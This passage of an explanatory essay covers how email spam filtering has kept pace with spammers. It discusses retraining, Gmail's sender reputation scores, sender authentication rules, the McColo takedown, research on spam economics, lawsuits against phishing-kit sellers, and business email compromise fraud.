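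SpamAssassin's developers wrote most of these rules by hand and released the six versions between nine and 29 months apart. Even though Hotmail could train a filter in an hour, it still had trouble staying ahead of spammers. Its engineers found that some new techniques worked well on a broad range of old mail, but that spammers adapted to them within a week of deployment. Phishing can change even faster. Taylor and colleagues wrote that in a campaign against one bank's customers, both the source and the content of the messages could "evolve hourly". By the time people have reported such a message and a program has trained a new filter, the spammer may already be sending a different message.

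Defenders can reply that retraining doesn't need to stop the first wave if it makes finding a new trick unprofitable. In the invented example from the beginning, a spammer earned $3 per million messages when 1% got through and $6 when 2% did. If he sends 10 million messages a day, doubling his success rate earns him an extra $30 a day. A trick that took $100 worth of work to develop would bring in $210 if the filter took a week to learn it, but only $30 if the filter took a day, so he would lose money. The calculation is less favourable to defenders when a program can produce new variations for almost nothing, or when a single successful fraud is worth thousands of dollars.

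Much spam also uses old techniques. Guerra and colleagues found that the latest version of SpamAssassin was the best match for only 60% of spam messages from 2010, and older versions matched the rest better. They suggested that some spammers were using old software or still believed in old methods. Spammers mostly stopped disguising words with HTML after SpamAssassin added rules against it in 2004, but they eventually used illegal characters in subject lines more often after a rule against that appeared. A filter that learns only from recent mail could stop catching old tricks that are still in use.

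Taylor and colleagues regarded Gmail's filter as a success for machine learning, but named "responding rapidly to new campaigns" as a remaining challenge. For the fastest changes, Google already relied on a running score for each sender, which was simpler than retraining and could change very quickly as reports came in.

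## The case for reputation: judging senders, links and accounts

Retraining a filter makes a spammer's old wording useless, but he can rewrite the message for free. In his 2014 account of Gmail's defences, which explains the principle behind Google's running score for each sender, Hearn argued that filters did best when they tracked things spammers had to pay for, such as the machines they sent from, the domains they linked to and the accounts they used. Once a domain had a bad record, the spammer had to buy another.

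### Blocklists and botnets

The simplest record of this kind is a blocklist, a shared list of IP addresses that have sent spam. The receiving server refuses mail from any address on the list. Hearn thought this worked better than matching text because each listing took away an address the spammer had paid for. Blocklists also caused bitter arguments, since the people who ran them decided whose mail got through, and some bulk mailers didn't think they were spamming.

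Some spammers switched addresses before blocklists could catch them. Most operators updated their lists hourly, so a spammer with enough bandwidth could send tens of millions of messages from one address in that time. Others rented botnets, which supplied fresh addresses very cheaply, with at least one botnet operator charging $3 a month per computer. *Detecting Spammers with SNARE* (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2009) cited earlier findings that roughly 10% of the addresses sending spam on any given day were new, and that up to 20% of the spam arriving at trap accounts came from addresses on no blocklist.

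Defenders responded by listing in advance the address ranges that internet providers assign to homes, where hardly anyone runs a mail server, and refusing all mail from them. Hearn recalled that botnets sent enormous amounts of spam, but that it was the easiest kind to filter and he spent very little time on it.

An IP address is a poor way to identify a sender. A legitimate business can inherit an address with a bad record or share one with a spammer. Domains are more stable and harder to obtain, but they are easy to forge, so a filter that keeps records on domains must first verify who is using them.

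### Proving who sent a message

Three technical checks, together known as sender authentication, now do this:

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework): the owner of a domain publishes a list of the IP addresses that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the connecting address is on the list for the domain in the envelope.
- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail): the sending server adds a digital signature to each message, and the domain's owner publishes the key for verifying it.
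- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance): the domain in the From line must match a domain that passed SPF or DKIM. The owner also publishes a policy for messages that fail.

Without DMARC, a spammer could pass SPF with their own domain in the envelope and still put a bank's address in the From line.

None of these checks shows that the sender is honest. When SenderID, a relative of SPF, came out in 2004, spammers at first used it more than legitimate senders did. They registered new domains and published the correct records for them. Wong, one of SPF's main promoters, listed this among the obvious moves for spammers in *Meng's White Paper on Sender Authentication Deployment*, along with taking over expired domains.

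At Gmail, passing authentication was weak evidence on its own that a message was legitimate. *Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007), a mailing-list summary of a paper by Google's Bradley Taylor, reports that Gmail could authenticate 74% of legitimate mail and about 40% of spam. A pass therefore divided the odds that a message was spam by about 1.85, while the word "very" divided them by 5.78 in Graham's borderline example.

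Luo, Young and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails*, found a similar pattern in mail that reached thousands of companies in January 2020. DMARC was moderately informative, with 30.0% of clean messages passing it compared with 10.4% of phishing messages. But 10.0% of clean messages and 10.1% of phishing messages passed both SPF and DKIM, so passing both did not help a filter tell them apart. The checks may look weaker than they are because the sample excluded mail that the companies had blocked before delivery.

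Authentication still helped defenders, because once a spammer proved that he owned a domain, they could keep a record of its behavior. An article in eWeek argued that spammers who published SPF records were "playing right into our hands".

### How Gmail scored senders

Taylor (2006), in *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service*, described the record Gmail kept. The method has three steps:

1. Identify the sending domain, using SPF and DomainKeys, a forerunner of DKIM. If a domain has published no SPF record, guess whether the sending machine is likely to belong to it.
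2. Give the domain a score from 0 to 100, which estimates what percentage of its mail is legitimate. The score combines users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" with the filter's own verdicts on the domain's past mail.
3. Compare the score with two thresholds. With Metro's illustrative values, mail from a domain below 5 is spam, mail from a domain above 80 goes to the inbox, and a statistical filter examines everything in between.

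Hearn added that users' clicks counted for much more than automatic verdicts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each click counts as 20 verdicts, and that the filter has judged 9,500 of a shop's 10,000 messages legitimate and 500 spam. On those verdicts alone, the shop scores 95 and its mail goes straight to the inbox. But 200 recipients clicked "Report Spam" and 10 clicked "Not Spam". Adding those clicks brings the totals to 9,700 for legitimate mail and 4,500 for spam. The score falls to 68, and the statistical filter starts checking the shop's messages.

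In the real system, few domains had reputation scores in the middle of the range. Buchheit (2007), in *Email blackmail is unnecessary*, quoted Taylor's finding that spammers' domains clustered around zero, while most others were grouped more loosely between 90 and 100. eBay scored 98.2, high enough for Gmail to deliver its mail automatically. Buchheit, who created Gmail, was arguing against internet providers that planned to charge businesses for guaranteed delivery, because he thought a good reputation could do the same job for free.

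When a domain had a clear record, the filter hardly had to read the message. It looked up a score that other people's clicks had largely determined. This adaptation happens entirely outside the filter, because only a single database entry changes when a domain turns bad.

Metro noticed, however, that Taylor's paper did not explain what happened to the roughly 60% of spam that Gmail could not authenticate. Domain scores alone cannot have dealt with most spam unless Gmail could also score unauthenticated senders.

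Taylor was also rather optimistic about errors. He reasoned that a domain with a score of zero must deserve it, because users who disagreed would have marked its mail "Not Spam". But a year later, Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that many users rarely looked in the spam folder. A domain the filter had misjudged could therefore keep its bad score.

### How one bad record spreads

Google extended the scores from domains to other features of a message, such as the links it contained, and let a bad score for one feature affect the others. Suppose that a machine with no record sends 100 messages that link to a domain with a score of 2. The filter marks all 100 as spam because of the link, and those verdicts give the machine a very low score. The next day, the spammer uses the same machine to promote a new domain with no record. The filter blocks the messages because of the machine's score,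 so the spammer earns nothing from the new domain.

To escape a bad reputation, a spammer has to replace everything at once. Hearn wrote that a spammer who failed to change even one small aspect of his mail lost all his links and addresses, and the money he had spent on them. This was a particular problem for spammers using botnets, because they had little control over the individual machines.

The more features the filter tracks, the harder a clean start becomes. If a spammer has a 95% chance of changing each feature, and his mistakes are independent, his chance of changing them all is 77% with five features (.95⁵) but only 36% with twenty (.95²⁰). He also has to guess what the features are, because Google kept most of them secret. Graham had wanted a filter that would work even if spammers knew exactly how it worked. Hearn thought secrecy was effective and that filters relied heavily on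 it.

### Why speed mattered

A filter has to let through some mail from senders with no record, since otherwise it could never gather data on what they send. This gives spammers a reason to send as much as possible before their scores fall. Google's first version calculated scores in batches, which took hours. Google eventually replaced it with one that recalculated them continuously in data centres around the world. Hearn considered even a three-minute delay too long.

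Each score was a moving average that gave more weight to recent mail. Suppose every update keeps 90% of the old score and takes 10% from the latest mail, and a spammer gains control of a domain with a score of 95. If he sends only spam, two updates bring the score down to 77, and the statistical filter starts to check his messages. After 28 updates the score is below 5, and the system blocks all his mail. With hourly updates, this takes more than a day. To block him within three minutes, the system would need to update the score about every six seconds.

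A real system could adjust scores by larger steps, but then a few mistaken reports would do more damage to an honest sender. Either way, updating a score is much faster than retraining a filter.

### The contest over links

A vice president of IronPort told Sutherland in 2006 that 80% to 90% of spam contained links (*IronPort's Web Reputation Security*). IronPort was launching a service that scored websites, so it had an interest in making this claim, but Hearn also described links as a critical battleground.

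At first spammers used ordinary links, and filters blocked any message that contained a known spam link. Spammers then disguised their links and asked readers to reassemble them. Many readers couldn't or wouldn't, and the spammers' profits fell.

Next, spammers registered random domain names in bulk. They chose domain endings that were cheap or free, and the reputation of whole endings, such as .cc, collapsed. When domain sellers began to crack down, spammers turned to sites that already had good reputations. They created pages on blogging sites such as Blogspot and LiveJournal, and hid their addresses behind link-shortening services. They also broke into ordinary websites, but this worked less well because most small sites rarely appear in legitimate mail and so had no strong reputation.

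A filter can't block every link to a popular blogging site without also blocking a lot of legitimate mail. Only the host can remove a spammer's page and leave the others up. Google and other large hosts connected their spam filters to their hosting services, so that a page disappeared automatically when its score fell too low. The early versions were too slow, so Hearn built one that worked in real time.

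This changed who could act as much as it changed how well the filter worked. Google could delete a page on its own service, but a company that only filtered mail would have had to ask the host to do it.

### The contest over accounts

Spammers could use a good sending record in the same way, by opening accounts at a webmail service. Their mail then came from a reputable domain and passed authentication. Gmail was especially attractive because Buchheit had decided not to include the user's IP address in outgoing messages. This protected people's privacy, but it also concealed spammers' addresses, and other providers could hardly refuse mail from Google.

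Google therefore tried to make accounts expensive. Much of its work against spam between about 2006 and 2010 went into filtering sign-ups. Hearn built a system that sent each new visitor a randomly generated, encrypted program designed to detect automated sign-ups. He said it wiped out the existing sign-up software.

Resellers' prices give a rough measure of how well this worked. A thousand Gmail accounts cost about $25 when Hearn's team started and roughly $100 by 2014, when a thousand Hotmail or Outlook.com accounts still cost $10. In the invented opening example, a spammer earned $300 per million delivered messages. At that rate, a Gmail account had to deliver about 83 messages to pay for itself at the old price and about 333 at the new one. If Google closed most accounts before they reached that number, spammers would lose money buying them.

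Google found it hard to push the price of an account much higher. It asked users who looked suspicious to confirm a phone number, so that real people could still get an account, but above a certain price it became profitable for spammers to buy SIM cards in bulk.

Spammers were paying these prices, which makes them better evidence than Hearn's statement that Gmail had more or less won. They also show that the victory was limited, because although Gmail had quadrupled the price of its accounts, a spammer who didn't need Gmail could buy ten times as many Hotmail accounts for the same money.

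### Judging senders without opening their mail

Hao and colleagues tested how well a filter could detect spam without reading any text. Their program, SNARE, used 13 features of how a message was sent. The most useful was the sender's autonomous system, a network controlled by one organisation, such as an internet provider. Just three of these networks contained more than 10% of the addresses that sent spam.

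Several other features reflected how botnets operate. About 90% of legitimate messages travelled 2,500 miles or less, compared with 28% of spam. Legitimate mail peaked in the morning and dropped at the end of the working day, but spam stayed steady until about 9 p.m., when it fell, probably because people were switching off their infected computers. Spam also tended to come from addresses close to those of many other senders.

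The researchers used two weeks of data from 2007, supplied by McAfee, a security company. They set the program to catch 70% of spam, about as much as blocklists caught at the time, and measured how often it misclassified legitimate mail.

| Information used | False positives |
|---|---|
| Sender's network only | 0.76% |
| First packet of data from the sender | 0.44% |
| The above, plus number of recipients and message size | 0.29% |
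| The above, plus the sender's previous 24 hours | 0.20% |
| Everything, for addresses not seen in training | 5.2% |

Spam made up about 95% of the mail in the data. Out of 1,000 messages, SNARE would have stopped 665 of the 950 spam messages and almost none of the 50 legitimate ones, leaving about a third of the mail for a slower filter to check. Hao and colleagues proposed SNARE as a first line of defence because a service that relied on it alone would let through the other 285 spam messages and be unusable.

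The test was also easier than real filtering. The labels came from McAfee's reputation system, and Hao and colleagues used only the messages McAfee was certain about, which left out the borderline senders who cause most of the trouble. Exempting the 50 networks with the most false positives each day reduced the false-positive rate to 0.14%, but those networks changed from day to day, so an operator would have to keep revising the list.

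Another comparison suggests that reputation was not the main defence everywhere. In Biggio and colleagues' tests on image spam, adding a Bayesian filter to SpamAssassin's basic rules helped much more than adding blocklists and other network checks. However, public blocklists were much cruder than Gmail's scores, and the tests may have overstated how well the Bayesian filter worked.

### Rules for bulk senders

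Reputation works better when every large sender has a verified name, and the big providers are now powerful enough to require one. In 2022, Google began requiring some form of authentication for mail to Gmail. Since February 2024, it has set stricter rules for anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, these bulk senders must use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and include a one-click way to unsubscribe in marketing messages. They should also keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1% (5 complaints in a mailing of 5,000) and never let it reach 0.3% (15 complaints).

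Google counts mail from all of a domain's subdomains together, and a domain that once qualifies as a bulk sender remains one permanently. A spammer could stay under the limit by spreading mail over many domains, but would need about 200 of them to send a million messages a day to Gmail.

Enforcement has become stricter. In April 2024, MediaPost reported that Google was about to start rejecting a percentage of the mail that broke the rules, and that Yahoo was enforcing an identical policy. Google stepped up its enforcement in November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections. Since 5 May 2025, Microsoft has applied the same three checks to domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com accounts, according to its *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*. It planned to send failing mail to the junk folder at first, but its *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* now explains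 the error that senders get when it refuses their messages.

The rules greatly reduced unauthenticated mail. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users fell by 75% after the 2022 requirement. In *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, Valimail, which sells authentication services, relays Google's own later figures for the bulk-sender rules: a 65% reduction and 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024.

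None of these figures measures how much less spam people received. A spammer who publishes the right authentication records also reduces the number of unauthenticated messages, and the false notice from the Romanian bank passed authentication in August 2026. The rules make it harder to pose as somebody else's domain and easier to track each sender's history, but filters still have to use that history to identify spam.

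### New senders, stolen records and innocent casualties

A system based on past behaviour can't distinguish an honest new business from a spammer with a new domain, because neither has a history. SNARE was meant to solve this problem by using a new address's neighbours and sending patterns, but it misclassified 5.2% of the legitimate mail from such addresses as spam, 26 times its usual rate. Google puts new domains on a faster enforcement timetable, which at least shortens the period in which they can break the rules.

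Spammers can also exploit a good reputation that somebody else has earned. Hearn wrote that some turned to this in about mid-2010, when Gmail's defences had made older methods unprofitable. They broke into people's accounts with stolen passwords and wrote to their contacts, and Google set up a separate team to stop them. Spammers would hardly have gone to so much trouble if bad reputations hadn't been costing them money, but once they had broken into an account, its good reputation helped them.

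The same problem exists for whole networks. Luo and colleagues studied more than 800,000 phishing messages that companies received in three separate months of 2020 and 2021. Over a third came from highly reputable networks, including those of Amazon and Microsoft, which rent computers to anyone. These networks send mostly legitimate mail, so companies can't realistically block them. Many other phishing messages came from networks that sent little else, but those networks changed from month to month, so a fixed list of them soon became useless.

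Luo and colleagues added continuously updated scores to the working filter of Barracuda, an email security company. Over four and a half months, the filter caught 3% to 5% more attacks than it had with its existing classifiers alone. That is a useful gain for a mature product, but far too small to deal with a third of all phishing.

A few spam reports can ruin a small sender's score. If a choir sends a newsletter to 100 people and one of them clicks "Report Spam", its complaint rate is 1%, ten times Google's recommended limit for bulk senders. The limit doesn't apply to the choir, but any score based on so few messages will be unreliable.

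Larger legitimate senders can also have mail rejected because of authentication failures. In March 2026, kho_dxc asked for help on a Microsoft forum because Outlook.com was returning many of the 20,000 to 25,000 notices that a public service sent each day (*Failed to send emails to outlook/hotmail recipients, returns error 550 5.7.515*, 2026). The messages passed SPF and DMARC but failed DKIM. A single forum post can't show how common this is, but Luo and colleagues noted that earlier studies had found broken or badly configured authentication to be very common.

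Small mail providers are also at a disadvantage, because they see too little mail to calculate good scores of their own. Taylor hoped that somebody would offer a public service like Gmail's, and *RepuScore* (Singaraju and Kang, 2007) proposed a way for organisations to pool their records. Buchheit hoped that Google would publish its scores, but it had not when he wrote. A SpamAssassin developer replied that the only public reputation data were still the old blocklists.

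### What encryption would take away

Gmail's method requires the provider to read all mail, including the legitimate messages that give senders a good record. End-to-end encryption would prevent this, because only the sender's and recipient's devices could read a message. Hearn wrote his account to explain why he thought this kind of filtering was so hard to combine with encryption.

The obvious solution is for the recipient's mail program to decrypt each message, extract its features and send a report to a central service. Hearn raised several objections:

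- The reports would tell the service who was writing to whom and which links they exchanged, which is much of what encryption is supposed to hide.
- The service couldn't check the reports. Today a spammer who wants to vote for his own mail must at least send it, but under this system he could invent good reports about messages that never existed. Businesses could invent bad ones about their competitors.
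- Spammers could study the mail program and learn exactly which features they needed to change.
- Most phones had too little battery power to filter all their owner's mail.

He also saw a conflict with anonymity. Closing accounts works only if new ones cost something. The usual proof that someone is a real customer is a phone number, which can often be traced to a person.

Hearn's argument is stronger for links and other features inside the message than for senders. SNARE's features included none of the message text, and a server that carries encrypted mail still has access to the connecting address, the time and the size of the message. It can also check whether a message was really sent, so it could reject reports about messages that never existed. SNARE learned from labels that partly depended on message contents, but users' clicks could replace some of those labels. Encryption would therefore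 leave a provider with sender and account scores, but without the links that made it so expensive for a spammer to start again.

Hearn suggested that senders might instead establish a reputation by irrevocably giving up a sum in bitcoin and using the proof of payment as an anonymous identity. They could then send as much mail as they liked, but if they sent spam, the identity would lose its value and they would have to pay again. Hearn preferred this to charging for every message, which would also punish mailing lists and other bulk mail that people want.

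*Sandi* (2024) describes a reputation system that gives up some of the secrecy Hearn valued. Senders can look up their own scores, and recipients see a score when a message arrives. Senders with decent scores have a reason to participate, because recipients are more likely to take their messages seriously.

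## The case for human work: analysts, abuse teams and legal action

A program kept Gmail's reputation scores up to date, but people decided to score links as well as domains and thought of deleting a spammer's page when its score fell. This suggests another explanation for how defenders kept up, in which people did the reasoning and the filter applied their conclusions to billions of messages.

### From a new trick to a new rule

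When spammers find a trick that gets past the filter, an engineer can respond in five steps. The numbers in this example are invented, but the trick is the one in the false notice from the Romanian bank:

1. Notice the campaign. In one hour, users report 10,000 messages that the filter delivered.
2. Work out the trick. The engineer reads some of the messages and sees that each link gives its destination in hexadecimal digits, so the filter finds no domain name to look up.
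3. Write a test. A few lines of code can detect a link of this kind.
4. Run the test on old mail. It matches 9,000 of the 10,000 reported messages, but also 40 out of a million legitimate ones, mostly automatic notices from office equipment.
5. Release it and watch for complaints.

Even at an error rate of forty in a million, a service that handles 500 million legitimate messages a day would lose 20,000 of them. Gmail's engineers evidently missed this kind of error when one of their patterns made Olivia Gradina's mail disappear.

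The engineer can limit the damage by making the test a feature instead of a rule. A rule blocks every message it matches, whereas a feature is one piece of evidence whose weight is set during training. Taylor and colleagues described how Gmail used hard-wired rules alongside learned ones. Engineers still had to think of good features, but they no longer had to decide how to combine them or how much to trust each one. But a new feature has no effect until the next retraining.

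Features people devise can make a large difference, as about 20 extra clues did in Sahami and colleagues' filter. People also wrote most of SpamAssassin's rules and compiled the lists of home connections that should not send mail directly. A classifier that read only messages could not have produced those lists, because the messages did not contain the evidence.

### Gmail's abuse teams

Hearn spent about four and a half years on Gmail's abuse team, which shared software and emergency on-call duty with the spam team. Some of the two teams' work took effect before a spammer had sent anything. For example, Hearn's programs for detecting automated sign-ups examined the software opening an account, so the wording of any later spam made no difference.

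Hijacked accounts were a harder problem. A filter might recognise spam from a stolen account, but it couldn't return the account to its owner. Hearn led a new team that fought the hijackers for about two and a half years before Google declared victory in early 2013.

That is very slow compared with Microsoft, which could train a new filter in an hour, and Hearn was judging his own team's success. But the team was dealing with an attack on passwords, which retraining a spam filter would never have defended against.

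A provider has this kind of power only over its own users. Hearn thought central control made everything "a million times easier", because a company that runs the whole system can change any part of it and close any account. No company runs all of email, so when spam comes from machines outside a provider's control, somebody has to persuade the companies that connect those machines to the internet to disconnect them.

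### The disconnection of McColo

The owner of a botnet needs servers to send it instructions. In 2008 several of the largest botnets had theirs at McColo, a hosting company in California. Spamhaus, an organisation that publishes blocklists, had been warning about McColo for several years without result. Then the journalist Brian Krebs investigated the company for the Washington Post. After seeing his findings, the two firms that connected McColo to the internet withdrew their services, and it went offline on 11 November.

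*How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) reports that six major botnets lost contact with the computers they controlled after the shutdown. The computers were still infected, but they received no instructions to send spam. American Banker's *Spam Takes a Holiday With Host Takedown* quotes a researcher's estimate that spam fell by as much as 40% within hours. *So Long McColo Lows, Oh Well* (Hines, 2009) puts the fall at between 50% and 75%.

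Clayton checked such claims against the mail of a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Legitimate mail stayed at roughly 1.1 to 1.6 million messages on most weekdays, while spam fell sharply. Spam to nonexistent addresses fell especially far, from up to 900,000 rejected messages a day before the disconnection to about 50,000 afterwards. Rejections by blocklist also fell more steeply than spam as a whole.

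The botnets had evidently been sending a lot of spam that was easy to stop without reading it. The fall in total volume therefore overstates the relief for ordinary users, because many of the missing messages would never have reached an inbox. Some mail operators saw no decrease. Kelly (2008), in *McColo and SPAM*, reported a dramatic one at his Irish hosting company, but he was replying to someone who received more than two million messages a day and had seen no change.

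Spam was already slowly returning when Kelly wrote in December, and by 7 February 2009 Hines considered the quiet period over, less than three months after it began. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found that volume had returned to its old level, even though 87% of the regions that sent spam had seen some reduction. At least one botnet, Srizbi, seems to have had a built-in way of finding new servers when it lost the old ones. Spamhaus pointed out that the disconnection had probably disrupted any police investigations into McColo's customers.

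### How many messages it takes to make a sale

Spammers would bother to rebuild only if spam paid. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how well it paid by infiltrating the Storm botnet. Storm's owners sent their orders through a layer of infected computers to the ones that sent the spam. The researchers ran eight of the computers in that layer. When an order passed through, they replaced its links with links to their own copy of the pharmacy that the spam advertised. Visitors could fill a shopping cart but got an error message when they tried to pay.

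The researchers followed the pharmacy campaign for 26 days in March and April 2008.

| Stage | Number | Per million messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that Storm tried to send | 347,590,389 | 1,000,000 |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 238,000 |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 30 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.08 |

The 28 orders came to $2,731.88, or about $8 per million messages. Renting a botnet cost a little under $80 per million, so a hired mailing would have cost about ten times the value of the orders, even before the pharmacy took its share. Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's owners were running the campaign themselves. The researchers estimated that their own go-betweens handled about 1.5% of the botnet, so its pharmacy sales would be roughly $3.5 million a year if it sent spam continuously.

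These estimates are shaky because they depend on 28 people who might have changed their minds before paying, and Kanich and colleagues warned strongly against applying their rates to other spam. But if profits were this thin, people could badly hurt the business by raising any of its costs. For example, closing a spammer's website days after the mailing would still lose him customers, because about 10% of visits came between a week and a month after the message.

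### Following the money

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of their business that spammers would find hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, identified the sales organisations behind the websites, and made more than 100 purchases.

One purchase began with a Viagra advertisement that the Grum botnet sent on 27 October. The link led to a nine-day-old domain from a Russian registrar. The server that translated the domain name into an address was in China, the website was on a machine in Brazil, and the shop belonged to a sales programme based in Russia. The payment page came from a machine in Turkey, and the money went to a bank in Baku, Azerbaijan. Ten days later the pills arrived from Chennai, India.

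Spammers can easily replace most of these links in the chain. The spam the researchers collected led to almost 18 million different domains, but a few banks handled the payments for 95% of the drugs, software and fake luxury goods. According to the project page at ICSI, a computer science institute in Berkeley, the bank in Baku handled more than 60% of the researchers' own purchases.

A spammer can register a new domain in minutes but presumably needs much longer to find another bank that will accept card payments for him. Card networks such as Visa can fine or expel their member banks. Levchenko and colleagues thought any such pressure was too weak at the time to stop the trade. UC San Diego, where many of them worked, suggested that action by Western governments might succeed.

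The purchases revealed a weak point but couldn't show what would happen if somebody attacked it. They also covered only spam that sells something, and a phisher who steals passwords doesn't need a bank that accepts card payments.

### Taking scammers to court

Google has recently tried to stop phishing by suing the people who supply the tools, though its two latest cases concern text messages rather than email. In November 2025 it sued the sellers of Lighthouse, a kit for building phishing websites, accusing them of misusing its logos and breaking an American law against organised crime. Krebs on Security (2025) reported Google's claim that Lighthouse offered more than 600 templates for imitating over 400 organisations. Google said a court order had effectively shut Lighthouse down within hours, according to The Next Web's *Google sues suspected Chinese cybercrime ring that used Gemini to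 build scam websites*.

On 12 June 2026 Google sued a second group, called Outsider Enterprise, which it believed was based in China. Google said in *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more* that the group had sent Android users 2.5 million text messages with links to fake websites in two weeks of May. Users flagged 55,000 of the group's texts in that time, or about one in 45. According to TechCrunch's *Google sues alleged Chinese cybercrime operation over AI-generated scam texts*, the scammers also bought advertisements and coordinated their work on Telegram, a messaging service.

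The complaint's main allegation about AI was that members encouraged one another to code their websites with Gemini, Google's AI chatbot, according to Claims Journal's *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says* (2026). The group's own software cost $88 a week or $200 a month, according to Сизов's *Google подав до суду на китайську кіберзлочинну організацію* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's report. The FBI, which seized several of the group's domains, blamed it for 3.87 million stolen cards and $1.9 billion in losses since July 2023. Google had put the losses only "in the millions", and no court has tested either figure.

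The security writer Bruce Schneier supported the suit but was unsure whether it would have any effect (Schneier on Security's *Google Is Suing Chinese Scammers Who Are Using Gemini* (2026)). Google admitted that litigation alone would not end the problem. It didn't know the defendants' real names, so it had little chance of collecting damages. The Lighthouse case suggests that a court order can still cut off the services they use.

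Shutting down one kit also leaves the others operating. According to the Washington Examiner's *Google sues suspected AI scam network*, Google detected more than 1.59 million links connected to Outsider between November 2025 and April 2026, the months after the Lighthouse suit. In 2014 Hearn had described spam by text message as uncommon because phone companies filtered it and governments punished senders, but neither was enough to keep these scams out.

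### How much people could do

People could never have read all the mail. An analyst who spends ten seconds on each message gets through 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so a service that receives a billion spam messages a day would need about 347,000 analysts. At this scale, human work helps only if a program can apply the results repeatedly.

It is hard to say how much of the filtering depended on such work, because neither Hearn nor Taylor and colleagues said how many analysts Gmail had or what share of blocked messages hand-written rules caught.

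The TREC tests suggest filters can handle routine changes in spam without an analyst, as long as somebody labels the new messages. Automatic systems could also respond faster than an analyst. Of the Storm computers that reported back to Kanich and colleagues, 81% appeared on a blocklist of machines that had sent mail to trap accounts. Most of these were listed before they received the orders the researchers saw, and half of the rest were added within an hour and a half. The list held between 4 and 6 million addresses at any time, so people can't have examined each one.

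People mattered more when the defence had to change. A program could run a blocklist or update a sender's score, but somebody first had to think of setting up trap accounts or keeping a record of each domain. Retraining Gmail's filter would not have produced Gmail's checks on new accounts, and filtering could not have revealed which bank in Baku was taking the payments.

Spammers can also adapt to an inventive defence within weeks. Lecture slides from ICSI describe researchers who spent about $5,000 on 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers, then trained a program that detected millions of other accounts made from the same templates. Immediately after Twitter acted on the results, 90% of the accounts the researchers bought arrived already suspended. Two weeks later, 50% did. The sellers never changed their prices, whereas Google's long effort against automated sign-ups had quadrupled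 the price of a Gmail account.

A temporary gain can still be worthwhile if it takes little effort. Kanich and colleagues cited an estimate of more than 120 billion spam messages a day in 2008. If the disconnection of McColo halved that for just one month, spammers sent about 1.8 trillion fewer messages because of a newspaper investigation and the decisions of two companies.

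## The case for general reasoning: language models as filters

Filters that rely on word counts and reputation scores can detect only whether a message or its sender resembles earlier spam. That is enough for most spam, but some fraud looks so much like ordinary business mail that a filter may have to infer what the sender is trying to achieve, as an analyst can with an unfamiliar message. Large language models might be able to do this even for new tricks, because people can instruct them in ordinary language without training them on labelled spam.

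### A polite request for money

Business email compromise (BEC) is fraud in which a criminal poses as a colleague, supplier or adviser and asks for money, sometimes from that person's hijacked account. *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (2025) lists several forms, including false orders from the chief executive, false invoices from a supplier's real account, and requests to pay someone's salary into a different bank account.

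The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts the complaints victims made to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. The last column shows the average loss per complaint.

| Year | BEC complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

Victims made nearly eight times as many complaints about phishing and spoofing in 2025, but reported losing only $216 million, about $1,100 per complaint. The figures leave out victims who told nobody, and they don't measure how many attempts filters stopped.

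In the invented example from the opening, a million delivered spam messages earned the spammer $300. The average BEC loss equals the earnings from 410 million such messages, so spending days on a single victim can be profitable for the criminal.

In August 2025, the FBI received a complaint from people who were buying a home. They had wired more than $449,000 after an email that seemed to come from their lawyers. Suppose that a criminal plans a similar fraud, steals a lawyer's password and writes to a buyer called Anna from the lawyer's own account:

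> Dear Anna, everything is ready for Thursday. Our client account is under audit this week, so please send the funds to the account below instead. I'm in meetings until four, so email is best.

The filter has almost nothing to hold against this message:

| Evidence | What the filter finds |
|---|---|
| Words | Names and terms from Anna's real correspondence |
| Links and pictures | None |
| Sender authentication | A pass, because the lawyer's own mail server sent it |
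| Sender's record | Years of wanted mail |
| Comparison with known spam | No match, because only one copy exists |
| User reports | None until Anna discovers the fraud |

In Graham's filter, the names would count as good words and lower the message's score. Gmail's 2006 system might have delivered the message without running the statistical filter, because the domain had a good reputation. Retraining can't help Anna either, because the message is labeled only after the money is gone.

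The only evidence left is what the message says. It gives a new bank account, a deadline and a reason not to telephone, and a careful reader would find that combination suspicious. But law firms do change banks, and an honest lawyer could have written the same words. Even a perfect reader couldn't tell from the text alone whether the message was fraudulent, so Anna would have to call the lawyer on a number she already had.

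A filter could still recognise this kind of request and add a warning instead of blocking it. Suppose a company receives 50 genuine requests to change bank details for every fraudulent one, and checks each with a five-minute call. The 51 calls take a little over four hours, which is worthwhile if they prevent a $123,000 loss.

Criminals don't always have a hijacked account. If this one had written from a new webmail address in the lawyer's name, the filter could have used a lookup to find that Anna's lawyer had never used that address, without understanding the message. The argument for general reasoning is therefore strongest for hijacked accounts, where a reasoning filter also has the least evidence to work with.

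Investigators can use records of bank accounts from earlier frauds to stop some of these frauds after the filter has failed. In March 2025, a home buyer in Missouri received false instructions to wire more than $1.3 million, and an FBI team had the receiving account frozen. The next month, a city office in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The team recognised the account, the receiving bank questioned the transfer, and the sending bank recalled it. Across 3,900 fraud cases of various types in 2025, the team froze 58% of the money that criminals had tried to steal.

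### Spam written by language models

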